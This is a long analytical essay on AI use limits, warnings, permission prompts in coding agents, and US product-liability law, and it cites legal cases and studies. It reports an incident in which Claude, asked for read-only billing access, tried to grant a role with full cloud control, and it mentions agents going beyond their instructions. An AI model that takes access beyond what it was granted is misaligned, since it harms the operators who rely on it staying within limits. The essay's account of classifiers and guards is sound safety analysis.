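In the benefits office, the cap on bulk searches would stop the manager but hardly affect caseworkers, who open one file at a time. Drift would need a different measure, such as a monthly report to the head of the office on how many refusals were issued without anyone opening the file. The developer might never see that report, which would address most of the privacy concerns.

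### A customer that rejected the limits

The customers in these examples ignored a limit or never noticed it. In 2026 the US Department of Defense (now called the Department of War by the government) openly refused to accept one. The department had signed a $200 million contract with Anthropic in July 2025. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the dispute from the appeal court's opinion. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national-security work but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to include "any lawful use" wording in its AI contracts, and in February he gave Anthropic three days to agree. Anthropic refused. In early March Hegseth declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and the department ordered Anthropic's products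 removed within 180 days.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two separate legal powers. In August a federal judge in California found one designation unlawful, calling it "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). In September an appeal court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority held that the department had ample support to conclude that continued use of Claude posed a national-security risk covered by the law. In October Anthropic asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). On 20 November Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that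 the full court would probably rehear the case.

The courts were reviewing the designations, so their rulings don't settle who should decide what a model is for. In the department's favor, one can argue that Congress and the courts set the limits on military action, and that a commander can't plan around a supplier's reading of words like "autonomous". In Anthropic's favor, a model may be too unreliable for a use that is lawful, and the developer may be best placed to judge that. A company is also normally free to decide what it will sell. Both arguments have force, but they conflict less than the dispute suggests, because a government may refuse to buy a product with conditions attached and a developer may refuse to sell it without them. It is harder to say whether the government may then label the developer a security risk.

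The contract worked as a limit on scope in one respect, because it brought the disagreement into the open before either prohibited use became an accepted part of it. Such terms also depend heavily on bargaining power, since a small firm with one large customer would probably have signed.

### Should developers block what they warn against?

A developer that warns against a use has shown that it foresaw that use. Guide 51 also ranks warnings last among remedies. The people at risk are often bystanders, such as Gatlin or a benefits claimant, who never see the warning and couldn't act on it if they did. So if the developer can reasonably block the use, it seems wrong to rely on a warning in the manual.

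One objection is that some uses outside the stated scope are valuable, such as off-label prescribing. A rural clinic with no specialist might also reasonably consult a general chatbot. Developers tend to define scope by what they have tested, so a strict block would prevent customers from discovering good uses that nobody thought to test. This is a good reason to let a qualified operator override some blocks and record why. The objection is weaker when bystanders bear the risk, because a doctor can usually discuss an off-label drug with the patient, while a detective does not ask a suspect's permission to rely on a match.

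Customers may also object that they know their own work and are responsible for it. The benefits office is accountable to the public in a way its software supplier is not, and it may have a legal duty to look for fraud. But the developer can respect the office's judgement and still decline to supply a search function that it believes will produce mostly false accusations. The office can commission a tool that has been tested for finding fraud. Under EU law, a deployer that changes a system's purpose can take on the developer's duties, so the office has a reason to think carefully before repurposing one.

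Privacy is a more awkward problem, because the developer has to find out a user's purpose to block uses based on it. A chatbot's developer would have to read the conversation closely or demand identification to know whether a question about morphine comes from a nurse at a bedside or a novelist. A cap on bulk searches or a check on image quality doesn't require this information, which is a strong reason to prefer such limits.

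Out-of-scope uses of general-purpose models are hard to block, even if privacy is set aside. Suppose 1% of the health questions sent to a chatbot come from clinicians about to act on the answer, and a filter blocks 90% of those and 5% of the rest. About 85% of the blocked questions would then come from students, worried parents and others whom the developer had no reason to stop. A chatbot that answers but asks for missing details would probably do less harm than one that refuses.

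If developers had to block every use they warn against, they might warn against fewer uses. To avoid this, the duty to block a use would have to depend on what a developer could foresee and reasonably prevent, whether or not it had written a warning.

Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model. Once a customer runs the model on its own machines, the developer can't enforce a block. The customer can remove any filter, and the developer receives no logs. The developer can still train the model to decline some requests and attach a licence, but others can reverse the training, and the licence is hard to enforce. A firm that builds a benefits tool on such a model can enforce limits much more easily, because it still controls the search box.

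## Ignored warnings and routine approvals

Developers usually warn against a use that they can't block or choose not to block. A warning is easy to add and leaves the decision to the operator, who may know things the developer doesn't. But in the benefits office, staff have logged a confirmation for every notice shown above a summary and have checked hardly any of the summaries.

### Five steps from notice to action

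A warning prevents harm only if operators see it, understand it, believe it, remember it at the right moment and act on it. If nine in ten operators get through each of these five steps, the warning works for 0.9^5 of them, or about 59%. A brighter colour that made every operator see the warning would raise the figure only to about 66%, because some would still drop out at the other four steps.

Repetition and false alarms make a warning less effective at every stage, from noticing it to acting on it. Caseworkers stop noticing a warning that looks the same above good and bad summaries. An engineer may see a request to run a script without understanding that the script deletes files, and is less likely to open it if the last fifty were harmless. People stop believing an alarm that is usually false, and they forget training advice that nothing has since confirmed. Even a caseworker who notices,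 understands, believes and remembers a warning may skip checking the file because forty claimants are waiting and yesterday's checks found nothing.

Disbelieving a warning can be reasonable. Suppose an AI agent asks its user for permission a hundred times a day, and one request in a thousand is dangerous. A user who assumes the next request is safe will be right 99.9% of the time. A dangerous request will come about once every ten working days, and a user who takes ten seconds to read each request will spend nearly three hours reading for every dangerous one.

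An experiment in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) measured how people respond to permission prompts. Through a research vendor, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, although nothing dangerous would run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after fifty or more prompts.

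The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an engineer at work, but they knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful. The drop over a session is consistent with repetition wearing down attention. Repetition within the session can't be the whole explanation, though, because most testers approved the dangerous command even when it came early. Some may already have had a habit of clicking "approve", and others may not have understood the command.

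### Disclaimers in chatbot answers

Chatbots used to attach warnings to many of their medical answers. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) tested models released between 2022 and 2025 on 500 typical patient questions, asked three times each. The share of answers with a disclaimer that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice fell from 26.3% for 2022 models to 12.4% for 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 gave no disclaimers.

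Disclaimers clearly became less common, but the figures need some care. The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. The researchers did not count advice to see a doctor, which may help a patient more than a statement about what the model is. They also tested the models through programming interfaces, and the consumer products may behave differently. For questions about medical images, the paper reports a fall from 19.6% to 1.05%, but its results for the four 2025 models average about 10%, mainly because Gemini 2.0 Flash still included disclaimers for most chest X-rays.

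Newer models have since replaced all of these. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues, 2026) compares referrals as well as disclaimers by urgency, which is a better way to judge whether a patient gets useful advice.

Sharma and colleagues found that models that read images more accurately gave fewer disclaimers, and they worry that patients will mistake fluent answers for a clinician's. They did not test whether a disclaimer changes what a patient does. They recommend including one in every medical answer and adapting it to the seriousness of the case. Adapting the disclaimer seems more promising than including it every time, since people will probably ignore a sentence that appears in every answer, as happened with the notice in the benefits office.

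The old disclaimers were also poorly targeted. GPT-3.5 Turbo attached them to 80.7% of its answers about mental health but only 0.3% of those about drug safety and interactions, where one missing fact about the patient can make an answer dangerous. For drug questions, asking whether the patient takes blood thinners would do more good than a general warning.

### Lawyers and experts who knew the risk

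Patients may never have heard that chatbots invent things, but lawyers have much less excuse. In June 2023 a New York judge imposed a $5,000 penalty on two lawyers and their firm in *Mata v. Avianca* for citing decisions that ChatGPT had made up. The software writer Simon Willison hoped at the time that the publicity would keep other professionals from making the same mistake, but in *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025) he called that assumption naive.

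The best-known count of such cases is Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It also includes some decisions where AI use was alleged but not confirmed. According to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025), the database grew from 149 cases in June 2025 to 690 in December. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that it held 2,334 by late November 2026.

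This total is a poor measure of how often lawyers ignore warnings. Vaquill AI, a company that sells legal data, analysed the 1,492 American entries in October 2026 and found that 885 concerned people representing themselves, while 587 involved lawyers. Entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, and to 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. Nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI in those years, so the rise may reflect wider use of AI rather than less checking.

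The numbers have fallen more recently. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth. Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better models and tools, and doesn't think there are many cases, all things considered. If that is right, lawyers may be checking the software's output no more than before.

Output from better tools still needs checking. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which legal research products that retrieve real documents still gave false answers 17% to 33% of the time. Such errors can be harder to notice than an invented case, because the cited case exists and only its description is wrong.

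In a Delaware case in January 2026, the lawyer Richard Rollo filed a brief containing fictitious citations and made-up quotations. According to the judge's order in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (Will, 2026), Rollo filed a corrected version the day after the other side pointed this out. The new version removed the quotation marks but kept the false statements of law. It still cited one decision for a principle about fiduciaries' financial interests, although the decision was about using company money for personal benefit.

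Rollo almost certainly knew of the risk. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that he chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, was leading a trial of the AI tool he used, and had left the citations to a junior lawyer and a paralegal. It also reports that the firm had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. The court ordered Rollo to pay $2,500 and did not sanction the firm.

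Delegation of this kind can turn into routine approval even without a software prompt. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Judge issues public admonition 12000 sanctions for hallucinations* (2026) describes a case in which one lawyer drafted a filing with ChatGPT and did not check the citations. An associate read it and made a few changes but had not been assigned to check citations. The local lawyer relied on a colleague from out of state, glanced through the document and filed it. Each reader could assume that someone else had checked the citations, so the extra readers added reassurance but not much protection.

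Expert witnesses have made the same mistake. In *Kohls v. Ellison*, Minnesota's attorney general defended a law against political deepfakes with a declaration on the dangers of AI by Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor. Hancock had drafted it with a language model, and Greenberg Traurig's *Expert Testimony in the Age of Generative AI* (2025) reports that it cited two academic articles that did not exist and misattributed a third. As an expert on AI deception, Hancock presumably understood and believed the usual warnings, so the failure must have come at the last two steps, remembering them and acting on them.

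A warning about accuracy would not have helped in a Texas lawsuit over a fatal factory explosion. 404 Media's *Show How 3M Is 0% at Fault* published prompts in which an expert hired by the manufacturer 3M told ChatGPT what conclusion to reach. The plaintiffs' lawyers claim that ChatGPT wrote more than 80% of the expert's report, according to CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial*. They object to the report's authorship and bias, and it could be one-sided even if every fact in it were true.

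### Permission prompts in coding agents

Coding agents show the warning at the moment of decision, which should help users remember it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was originally set to ask its user before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93% of these prompts, and Anthropic's later figure, from August 2026, was 97%.

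A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because an attentive user would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were safe. The experiment with planted commands is much better evidence of carelessness. For comparison, Anthropic reports that users of the same product, Claude Code, reject 39% of the plans it presents for whole tasks. Many of those rejections are probably about taste rather than danger, but people do seem to read when there is something to decide.

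Many users also arrange to see fewer permission prompts. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting some commands run without approval. Most of these rules were so broad that they allowed almost anything, for example by approving every Python script. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips all permission checks.

Users become more permissive with experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, which covers an Anthropic study from February 2026, reports that new users automatically approve every action in about 20% of sessions, and that this share grows as they use the product more. Some of this increase may be justified trust in a tool they have seen work. Anthropic's text, which The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reproduces,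 also points out that the product asks for approval of every action by default, so some users may just be getting around to changing a setting they never wanted.

Anthropic's response was auto mode, in which software takes over most of the approving. The engineering post describes how it sorts actions:

| Action | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Reading and searching files | Allowed, because it changes nothing |
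| Actions covered by a user's narrow rule, such as running a code formatter | Allowed |
| Editing files inside the project | Allowed, because the project's history lets the user review the changes |
| Everything else, including most commands, web requests and changes outside the project | A classifier decides |

The classifier is a language model that evaluates each remaining action before it runs. A quick first pass outputs only yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags the action, a second pass reasons about it at more length. Auto mode also suspends any user rule broad enough to allow arbitrary code to run, since the riskiest commands would otherwise never reach the classifier.

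The classifier first compares the action with more than twenty blocking rules, which fall into four groups:

- destroying data or sending it outside the organisation
- weakening security, for example by switching off logs
- relying on things the agent has no reason to trust, such as login details it happened to find
- skipping review or affecting other people's work, for example by releasing software to customers without permission

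The classifier then checks for narrow exceptions, such as installing a package the project already lists, and finally checks whether the user authorised the action. Someone who types "clean up old branches" may mean only the copies on their own machine, so the classifier should stop the agent from deleting the shared ones. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to approve a dangerous step.

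When the classifier blocks something, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the decision returns to the user. The classifier is designed never to approve sending private code or passwords to an outside destination. A user who wants to do so has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode's classifier blocked 89.0% of the dangerous commands. It stopped 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers stopped only six that it let through. Blocking every command that either the classifier or the tester rejected would have raised the total to 89.6%. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, the classifier missed 17%, usually because it detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. It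 blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees.

Software can cope with more false alarms than a person can. Suppose that ten of an agent's 10,000 actions are dangerous. At these rates, the testers would have stopped one or two of them. Auto mode would stop eight or nine but also block about 40 harmless actions, so more than four-fifths of its blocks would be false alarms. A person would soon learn to ignore alarms that were wrong so often. The agent deals with most false alarms by trying another way, and the classifier's performance in the experiment did not decline as sessions got longer.

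Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several Claude Code plans in August 2026. The company has a commercial interest in agents that run for hours without interruption, and it ran most of the tests itself. Its comparison of real sessions is also weaker evidence than the experiment, because the people who chose each mode may have been doing different work. Among sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

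Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every prompt, and it still recommends personal review of high-stakes changes to live systems. The difficulty is that most people who click "approve" probably believe they read the prompts carefully.

### Why engineers rank warnings last

Safety engineers generally follow the order in ISO/IEC Guide 51, with safer design first, guards second and warnings last. Designing out the hazard protects everyone every time, including people who are tired or can't read. A guard can break, or someone can remove it, but it doesn't depend on the operator's attention. A warning has to get through all five steps each time, and bystanders such as Gatlin never see it.

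In one incident at Anthropic, an employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, and Claude tried to grant a role with full control of the cloud account. A classifier acted as a guard and blocked the attempt. Running the agent from an account that can't grant such roles would remove the hazard. A prompt asking "Allow this command?" would have been a warning, and the testers' results suggest it would have given little protection.

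A legal research tool could block any citation that it can't find in a court database, which would eliminate most invented cases. It could also catch false quotations by comparing each one with the text of the decision. Neither measure would have caught Rollo's corrected brief, which cited real cases and no longer used quotation marks. To help catch a brief like that, the tool might display the relevant passage beside each claim, but a lawyer would still have to read it.

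The ranking assumes that people leave the better measures in place. Claude Code also offers a sandbox, an enclosed environment in which the agent can do little damage. The ranking would put it ahead of any prompt, but Anthropic describes it as a lot of work to maintain, because each new capability needs its own configuration. If users give up on it and switch off all checks, they are worse off than they would be with a moderately good safeguard they can tolerate. Developers should therefore compare measures as people will use them, taking into account how many will turn them off.

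### When a warning is the only workable measure

Some hazards can't be designed out because they are part of the function the user wants. A delete command has to delete files, and the system may have no information about whether the user still needs them. Keeping a backup is better than a warning when possible, but nobody can recall an email once a stranger has read it. The best remaining measure may be for the agent to show the user the recipient and the attachment and ask for confirmation before sending.

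A chatbot that answers a question about a dose can't examine the patient, so it can't guard against an illness it doesn't know about. Blocking all such questions would turn away carers and nurses with good reasons to ask, but the chatbot can warn that the usual dose assumes healthy kidneys. The developer of an open-weight model may likewise have little left to offer its users beyond honest documentation.

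Sometimes a developer only has time to issue a warning. If the developer of the benefits tool discovered that summaries had been leaving out scanned letters, it should tell every office the same day, even if a repair would take a week. Such a warning has a good chance of working because it is new and describes a specific fault that caseworkers can look for. It would lose most of that advantage if the developer left it up for a year after the repair.

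Under the ranking, developers should use the better measures where they reasonably can, and these cases don't change that. But they suggest that warnings, like other interruptions, work best when kept for occasions when the operator has something specific to check. However, the system must then be able to detect when a warning is needed, and operators may take the absence of one as a sign that everything is fine.

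### Holding warned adults responsible

One serious argument is that adults who go ahead after a clear warning should bear the consequences. They made a choice, often to save time, and otherwise developers would have to treat every customer like the least careful one. Blocks and extra checks also burden the people who heeded the warning. And if others always bear the consequences of carelessness, people have less reason to be careful.

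Courts largely accept this argument for lawyers. In the Delaware case, Will held that a lawyer can't pass the duty of inquiry to a paralegal, let alone to an AI program. Lawyers are trained to check citations, have a professional duty to do so and can write the brief themselves. Experts face consequences too. *How Unchecked AI Exposes Expert Opinions To Exclusion* (Dyer, Karim and Park, 2025) describes consequences ranging from a mild rebuke to exclusion of the expert's opinions.

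When an operator ignores a warning, other people may suffer too. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* describes an appeal that included police testimony ChatGPT had invented. The lawyer paid the fine, but the mistake may also have hurt the client, who had ignored no warning. A client may likewise lose a case when a court throws out an expert's opinions.

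It is also uncertain how much punishment changes behaviour. Pfefferkorn notes in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* that the problem has persisted despite court orders, ethics opinions and training courses. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* reports a $59,500 payment by an Illinois firm and one of its partners. In the same article, Pfefferkorn suggests that it might take a "ruinous" fine to get lawyers' attention. Most fines are far smaller. Vaquill AI found a median of $3,000 among the American entries involving lawyers that recorded an amount.

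The argument is strongest when the person harmed is the one who ignored the warning, the warning was specific and timely, and the person had a realistic alternative. An engineer who reads that the agent may wipe a private test machine, then turns off every check on it, has little cause to complain when the agent does so. If the engineer turns off the checks on a hospital's live database, patients are exposed to a risk they never accepted.

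The caseworkers are a much weaker example. The warning they see is general and always present, their workload leaves no time to follow it, and claimants bear the loss. Even when an operator deserves blame, the developer may still have been wrong to leave out a safeguard that was easy to add. An office can discipline a caseworker for clicking without reading and also ask its supplier why the approval button works before anyone has opened the file. Whether the warning met the developer's legal duty is a question for product-liability law.

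## When product-liability law holds the maker responsible for misuse

A developer may have to pay for the harm its product does even when the operator ignored a warning. In the United States this depends mostly on state law, which varies and which judges have developed case by case. The American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and academics, set out the principles these laws share in its *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998). Many courts follow the Restatement at least in part, though they don't have to.

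Product-liability law mainly covers physical injury and property damage. A benefits claimant who lost only money would probably have to appeal the decision or bring another kind of lawsuit, so the benefits office is a poor example here. Suppose instead that a company sells hospitals an AI tool that suggests drug doses to nurses. The company built and tested it for adults, but nurses on some wards also use it for children, and a wrong dose injures one child.

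### Negligence, strict liability and three kinds of defect

The child's family could sue the developer in negligence, alleging that it failed to take reasonable care. They could also sue in strict liability, alleging that it sold a defective product. In principle, a strictly liable seller must pay however careful it was. Steenson (1998), in *A Comparative Analysis of Minnesota Products Liability Law*, goes through the Restatement's three kinds of defect:

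- A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's intended design. For example, one hospital might receive a corrupted copy of the dosing software.
- A design defect exists when a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and leaving it out makes the product not reasonably safe. The tool might accept a child's record although a simple age check could have rejected it.
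- A warning defect exists when reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced such a risk, with the same result for safety. The manual might not mention that nobody had tested the tool on children.

Only liability for manufacturing defects is fully strict. Liability for design defects and inadequate warnings depends on what was foreseeable and reasonable, and Steenson concludes that negligence principles govern both, whatever a court calls them. If a model gives a wrong dose, a court would more likely treat the error as a design defect, since every copy of the model would probably make similar errors. The error might still look like a manufacturing defect because the developer never intended it.

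### Defect, causation and shared fault

Misuse can matter to several issues in a product-liability case, so it is not a single defence that a developer either has or lacks. *When Is Misuse Reasonably Foreseeable?*, In Compliance's guide for manufacturers, explains that misuse can affect whether the product was defective, whether the defect caused the injury, and how much the injured person recovers. The Restatement makes the same point in comment p to section 2, which defines the three kinds of product defect.

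Comment m limits a seller's responsibility for defects to uses the seller can reasonably be expected to foresee, which do not include every conceivable abuse. In one of the Restatement's examples, a student climbs the back of a wooden chair to reach a high shelf and falls when a bar breaks. The manufacturer did not have to make the bars strong enough for that. By contrast, the developer of an adult dosing tool could easily have predicted that a nurse would use it for a tall fifteen-year-old.

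Courts have disagreed about which misuse is foreseeable. *In Compliance* lists cases, collected by the legal scholar David Owen, in which courts found it foreseeable that people would disable a machine's safety devices, but not that someone would throw a beer bottle against a utility pole. Courts split on whether it was foreseeable that young people would rock a vending machine until it fell on them.

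A claim that a manufacturer gave inadequate instructions can fail on causation if the operator ignored instructions that would have prevented the accident. In *GMC v. Saenz on Behalf of Saenz* (1994), a tyre blew out on an overloaded truck. The plaintiffs argued that the manufacturer should have given better instructions about overloading, but the Texas Supreme Court reversed a judgment in their favour because following the existing ones would have avoided the accident.

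Four years later, in *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998), the same court upheld a manufacturer's liability for a tyre that exploded after a mechanic ignored a clear warning against fitting it to a rim of the wrong size. The manufacturer had known of a safer design. The outcomes differed because Martinez challenged the tyre's design, whereas Saenz's family had challenged the instructions. Under comment l, a maker that could reasonably have adopted a safer design cannot rely instead on a warning that would leave a significant risk. The family of the injured child would therefore have a stronger claim if they challenged the missing age check rather than the size of the print in the manual.

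Section 17 of the Restatement allows a court to reduce damages when the injured person's own carelessness combined with the defect to cause the harm. States apply this differently. In Minnesota, Steenson explains, people who are more at fault than the company they are suing recover nothing from it. Some courts have refused to reduce damages when the product lacked a safety feature that would have protected against the conduct in question. The child in the hospital did nothing wrong, so the developer and the hospital would share the fault.

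### A printing press and a meat grinder

New York courts long rejected design claims when the danger was obvious, until the state's Court of Appeals abandoned that rule in *Micallef v. Miehle Co.* (1976). Paul Micallef, a printing-press operator, was holding a piece of plastic against the spinning cylinder to remove a speck of dirt from the printing plate when the machine pulled in his hand. He knew the danger, but everyone in the industry cleaned plates this way because stopping the press would have lost at least three hours. The manufacturer's representatives had watched the plant's workers do it.

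An engineer testified that at least three kinds of guard were available, two of them for more than 30 years, and that none would have interfered with removing the dirt. The court held that manufacturers must take reasonable care to avoid unreasonable risks in both intended use and "unintended yet reasonably foreseeable use". Micallef's knowledge of the danger was still relevant to whether he had been careless, but it no longer barred his claim. The court ordered a new trial without finding the manufacturer liable.

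For both the press operators and the caseworkers in the benefits office, the safe procedure was slow, the shortcut usually worked, and the people in charge benefited from it. A developer who sees the shortcut in its usage logs is in much the same position as the manufacturer whose representatives watched press operators take it.

In a second New York case, seventeen-year-old Luis Liriano lost his hand and lower forearm in a supermarket's meat grinder. Hobart had sold the machine with a guard, but the supermarket had removed it. New York's "substantial modification" defence protected Hobart against the design claim, but in *Liriano v. Hobart Corp* (1998) the state's highest court ruled that the defence does not always defeat a claim for failure to warn.

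In *Liriano v. Hobart Corp.*, the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, then upheld the jury's verdict against Hobart. It reasoned that even if everyone knows a meat grinder is dangerous, a worker may not know that a guard exists and that he can ask for one. The court compared such a warning to a road sign that points drivers to a detour as well as warning them of a steep hill. It also held that Liriano did not have to prove that a warning would have prevented his injury. Because missing warnings tend to cause such injuries, Hobart had to produce evidence that this case was different.

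Bowbeer and Killoran (1999), in *Liriano v. Hobart Corp*, criticize the decision from the defence side; Bowbeer was a lawyer at the manufacturer 3M. They point out that three rivets had held the guard in place for more than 30 years, and that Liriano could not read English. They also object that the ruling encourages more warnings about obvious dangers. This objection is serious because people quickly learn to ignore repeated warnings. But the ruling favours warnings that describe a safer way to do the job, which are more useful than another reminder to be careful.

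Later decisions depended partly on why the safeguard was removed. Winston & Strawn's *Second Circuit Upholds Dismissal in Meat Grinder Injury Case* describes a 2024 case in which butchers had removed a grinder's guard to work faster, and the manufacturer won. In *Hoover v New Holland N. Am., Inc*, the owner of a post-hole digger had removed a plastic shield that years of use had damaged beyond repair. A shield that wears out may itself be badly designed, and the New York Court of Appeals ruled against the companies that had distributed and sold the machine.

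New York also makes an exception for products deliberately built to work without the safeguard. The developer would have a good modification defence if a hospital's technicians rewrote the dosing tool to remove its age check, but a much weaker one if the developer had supplied a menu option to turn the check off. The same reasoning could apply to a coding agent with a setting that skips every permission prompt, although the courts made these rules with forklifts and grinders in mind.

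### What an age check is worth

Courts decide most design cases using the risk-utility test. In *Micallef*, the court described it as weighing the likelihood and gravity of harm against the burden of an effective precaution. That burden includes both the precaution's cost and any usefulness the product loses.

Suppose that without an age check, each ward using the dosing tool has a 1 in 2,000 chance per year of seriously injuring a child, and that such an injury costs $1 million on average. The expected harm is $500 per ward per year. An age check would prevent 80% of these injuries and cost the developer $60 per ward. It would also wrongly block 20 adult patients a year whose records lack a date of birth. If each block wastes five minutes of a nurse's time at $1 a minute, the lost usefulness comes to $100 a year.

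A stricter control would require a pharmacist to approve every dose. It would prevent 95% of the injuries but add a minute to each of the ward's 3,000 doses.

| Per ward per year | Expected harm | Cost of the control | Usefulness lost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | $500 | $0 | $0 | $500 |
| Age check | $100 | $60 | $100 | $260 |
| Pharmacist approves every dose | $25 | $60 | $3,000 | $3,085 |

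The age check avoids $400 of harm for a burden of $160, so the developer should probably have included it. Pharmacist approval avoids only $75 more and costs $2,900 more, so on these figures the tool would not be defective without it. Nurses may bypass the age check by typing a false date of birth. If that halved its effect, the check would still avoid $200 of harm, just enough to justify its burden. Below 32% effectiveness, it would cost more than it saved. Whether the law requires a control can therefore depend on evidence of how operators respond to it.

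Jurors rarely receive such neat figures, and they might put a very different value on a child's injury. According to the New Jersey Courts' model jury instructions, a design is not automatically defective because the proposed alternative is better on balance. The instructions also describe a disagreement about which test to use. New Jersey has relied on seven broad factors devised by the law professor John Wade, including the product's overall usefulness and the user's ability to avoid the danger. The Restatement's narrower test is whether the maker was right to leave out the particular feature that the injured person proposes.

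States also disagree about whether a design can be defective if no safer alternative exists. Texas generally requires a safer alternative, as its Supreme Court explained in *Genie Industries, Inc. v. Matak*, a case about a lift that tipped over when workers moved it with a man on the raised platform. The court ruled for the manufacturer, partly because the danger was obvious and there was no record of anyone else misusing the lift so badly. But in a 1983 case about a shallow swimming pool with a slippery vinyl bottom, New Jersey's highest court held that a jury could find that the pool's dangers outweighed its usefulness even if nobody could make a safer one.

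Whether a safer version counts as an alternative design may depend on how a court describes the product. Steenson reproduces the Restatement's example of a toy gun that fires hard pellets. One that fires table-tennis balls is a safer alternative if the product is simply a toy gun, but not if buyers want a realistic one. Courts could face the same question about a chatbot that acts as a companion. A version that discourages emotional dependence is an alternative design if the product is a chatbot, but if the product is an artificial friend, the developer will argue that this version is a different product.

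### When the customer is a business

AI models often pass through several companies before anyone uses them. Suppose a laboratory licenses a model to the firm that builds the dosing tool, and the firm sells the tool to a hospital. The laboratory and the firm could each argue that someone further along the chain was better placed to prevent the injury.

Keenan, Graham and Berglund (2026) explain in *Product Liability and Safety 2026* that in American law the sophisticated-user defence applies to failure-to-warn claims. Under this defence, a seller need not warn people about dangers they already know, or should know because of their expertise. The laboratory could reasonably expect the firm's engineers to know that language models sometimes invent numbers, but not to know about a fault that only the laboratory's own tests had revealed, such as a tendency to confuse milligrams with micrograms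 in long records.

The learned-intermediary defence comes from prescription-drug law, under which a drug company usually has to warn only the doctor, who decides whether the drug suits the patient. The firm could argue that it had warned the hospital's doctors and pharmacists about using the tool for children. The argument is convincing if one of them really assesses each dose, but less so if the firm's logs show that nurses accept nearly every suggestion within two seconds. A chatbot that a patient uses at home has no intermediary.

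A Texas court considered a similar argument outside medicine in *Aluminum Co. of America v. Alm*. The question was whether Alcoa, which had supplied a bottle-capping process, could meet its duty to warn consumers by warning the soft-drink bottler. A supplier that relies on a customer to pass on a warning needs good reason to think the customer will do so. A laboratory might get that assurance by contract, for example by requiring the firm to display certain limits on the nurse's screen. Mentioning the limits in an email to the firm's purchasing department would provide much weaker assurance.

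The component-supply defence is the most promising one for the laboratory. Under section 5 of the Restatement, the supplier of a sound component is not liable just because another company built a dangerous product with it. The supplier is liable if the component itself was defective, or if the supplier substantially participated in integrating it and the integration made the finished product defective. A laboratory that only sells access to a general model would therefore have a good defence against a claim about the missing age check. The defence would be weaker if its engineers had helped the firm design the dosing screen.

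A component maker can also have a duty to warn about the dangers of using its product with another company's. New York Appellate Digest's *Manufacturer's Duty to Warn Extends to Joint Use of Its Product* (2016) describes a case about valves on Navy ships that needed replacement packing containing asbestos. Another company made the packing, but the valve manufacturer still had to warn about it. The laboratory's position would be similar if its model could work only with an outside tool that the laboratory knew to be dangerous. Most models work with thousands of other programs, and a court would probably not require a warning about each of them.

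None of this helps the firm much with the age check. The first two defences concern warnings, and the firm designed the finished tool.

### Chatbots and the misuse defence

A court may have to decide whether a chatbot is a product before it can consider whether the chatbot is defective. Section 19 of the Restatement defines products as tangible personal property, along with other items whose distribution and use are similar enough to those of tangible property, and it excludes services. A chatbot is intangible and resembles a service in some ways.

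In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product-liability claims to continue in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a lawsuit over the death of a teenager who had used the companion app Character.AI. The judge treated the app as a product where the claims concerned defects in the app, but not where they concerned the ideas or expressions in its conversations. Abungu cites the case as a sign that courts are increasingly open to treating AI systems as products. The ruling is a modest precedent because it came before any trial and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026. Its distinction may also be hard to apply, since a chatbot's design is apparent mainly in its conversations.

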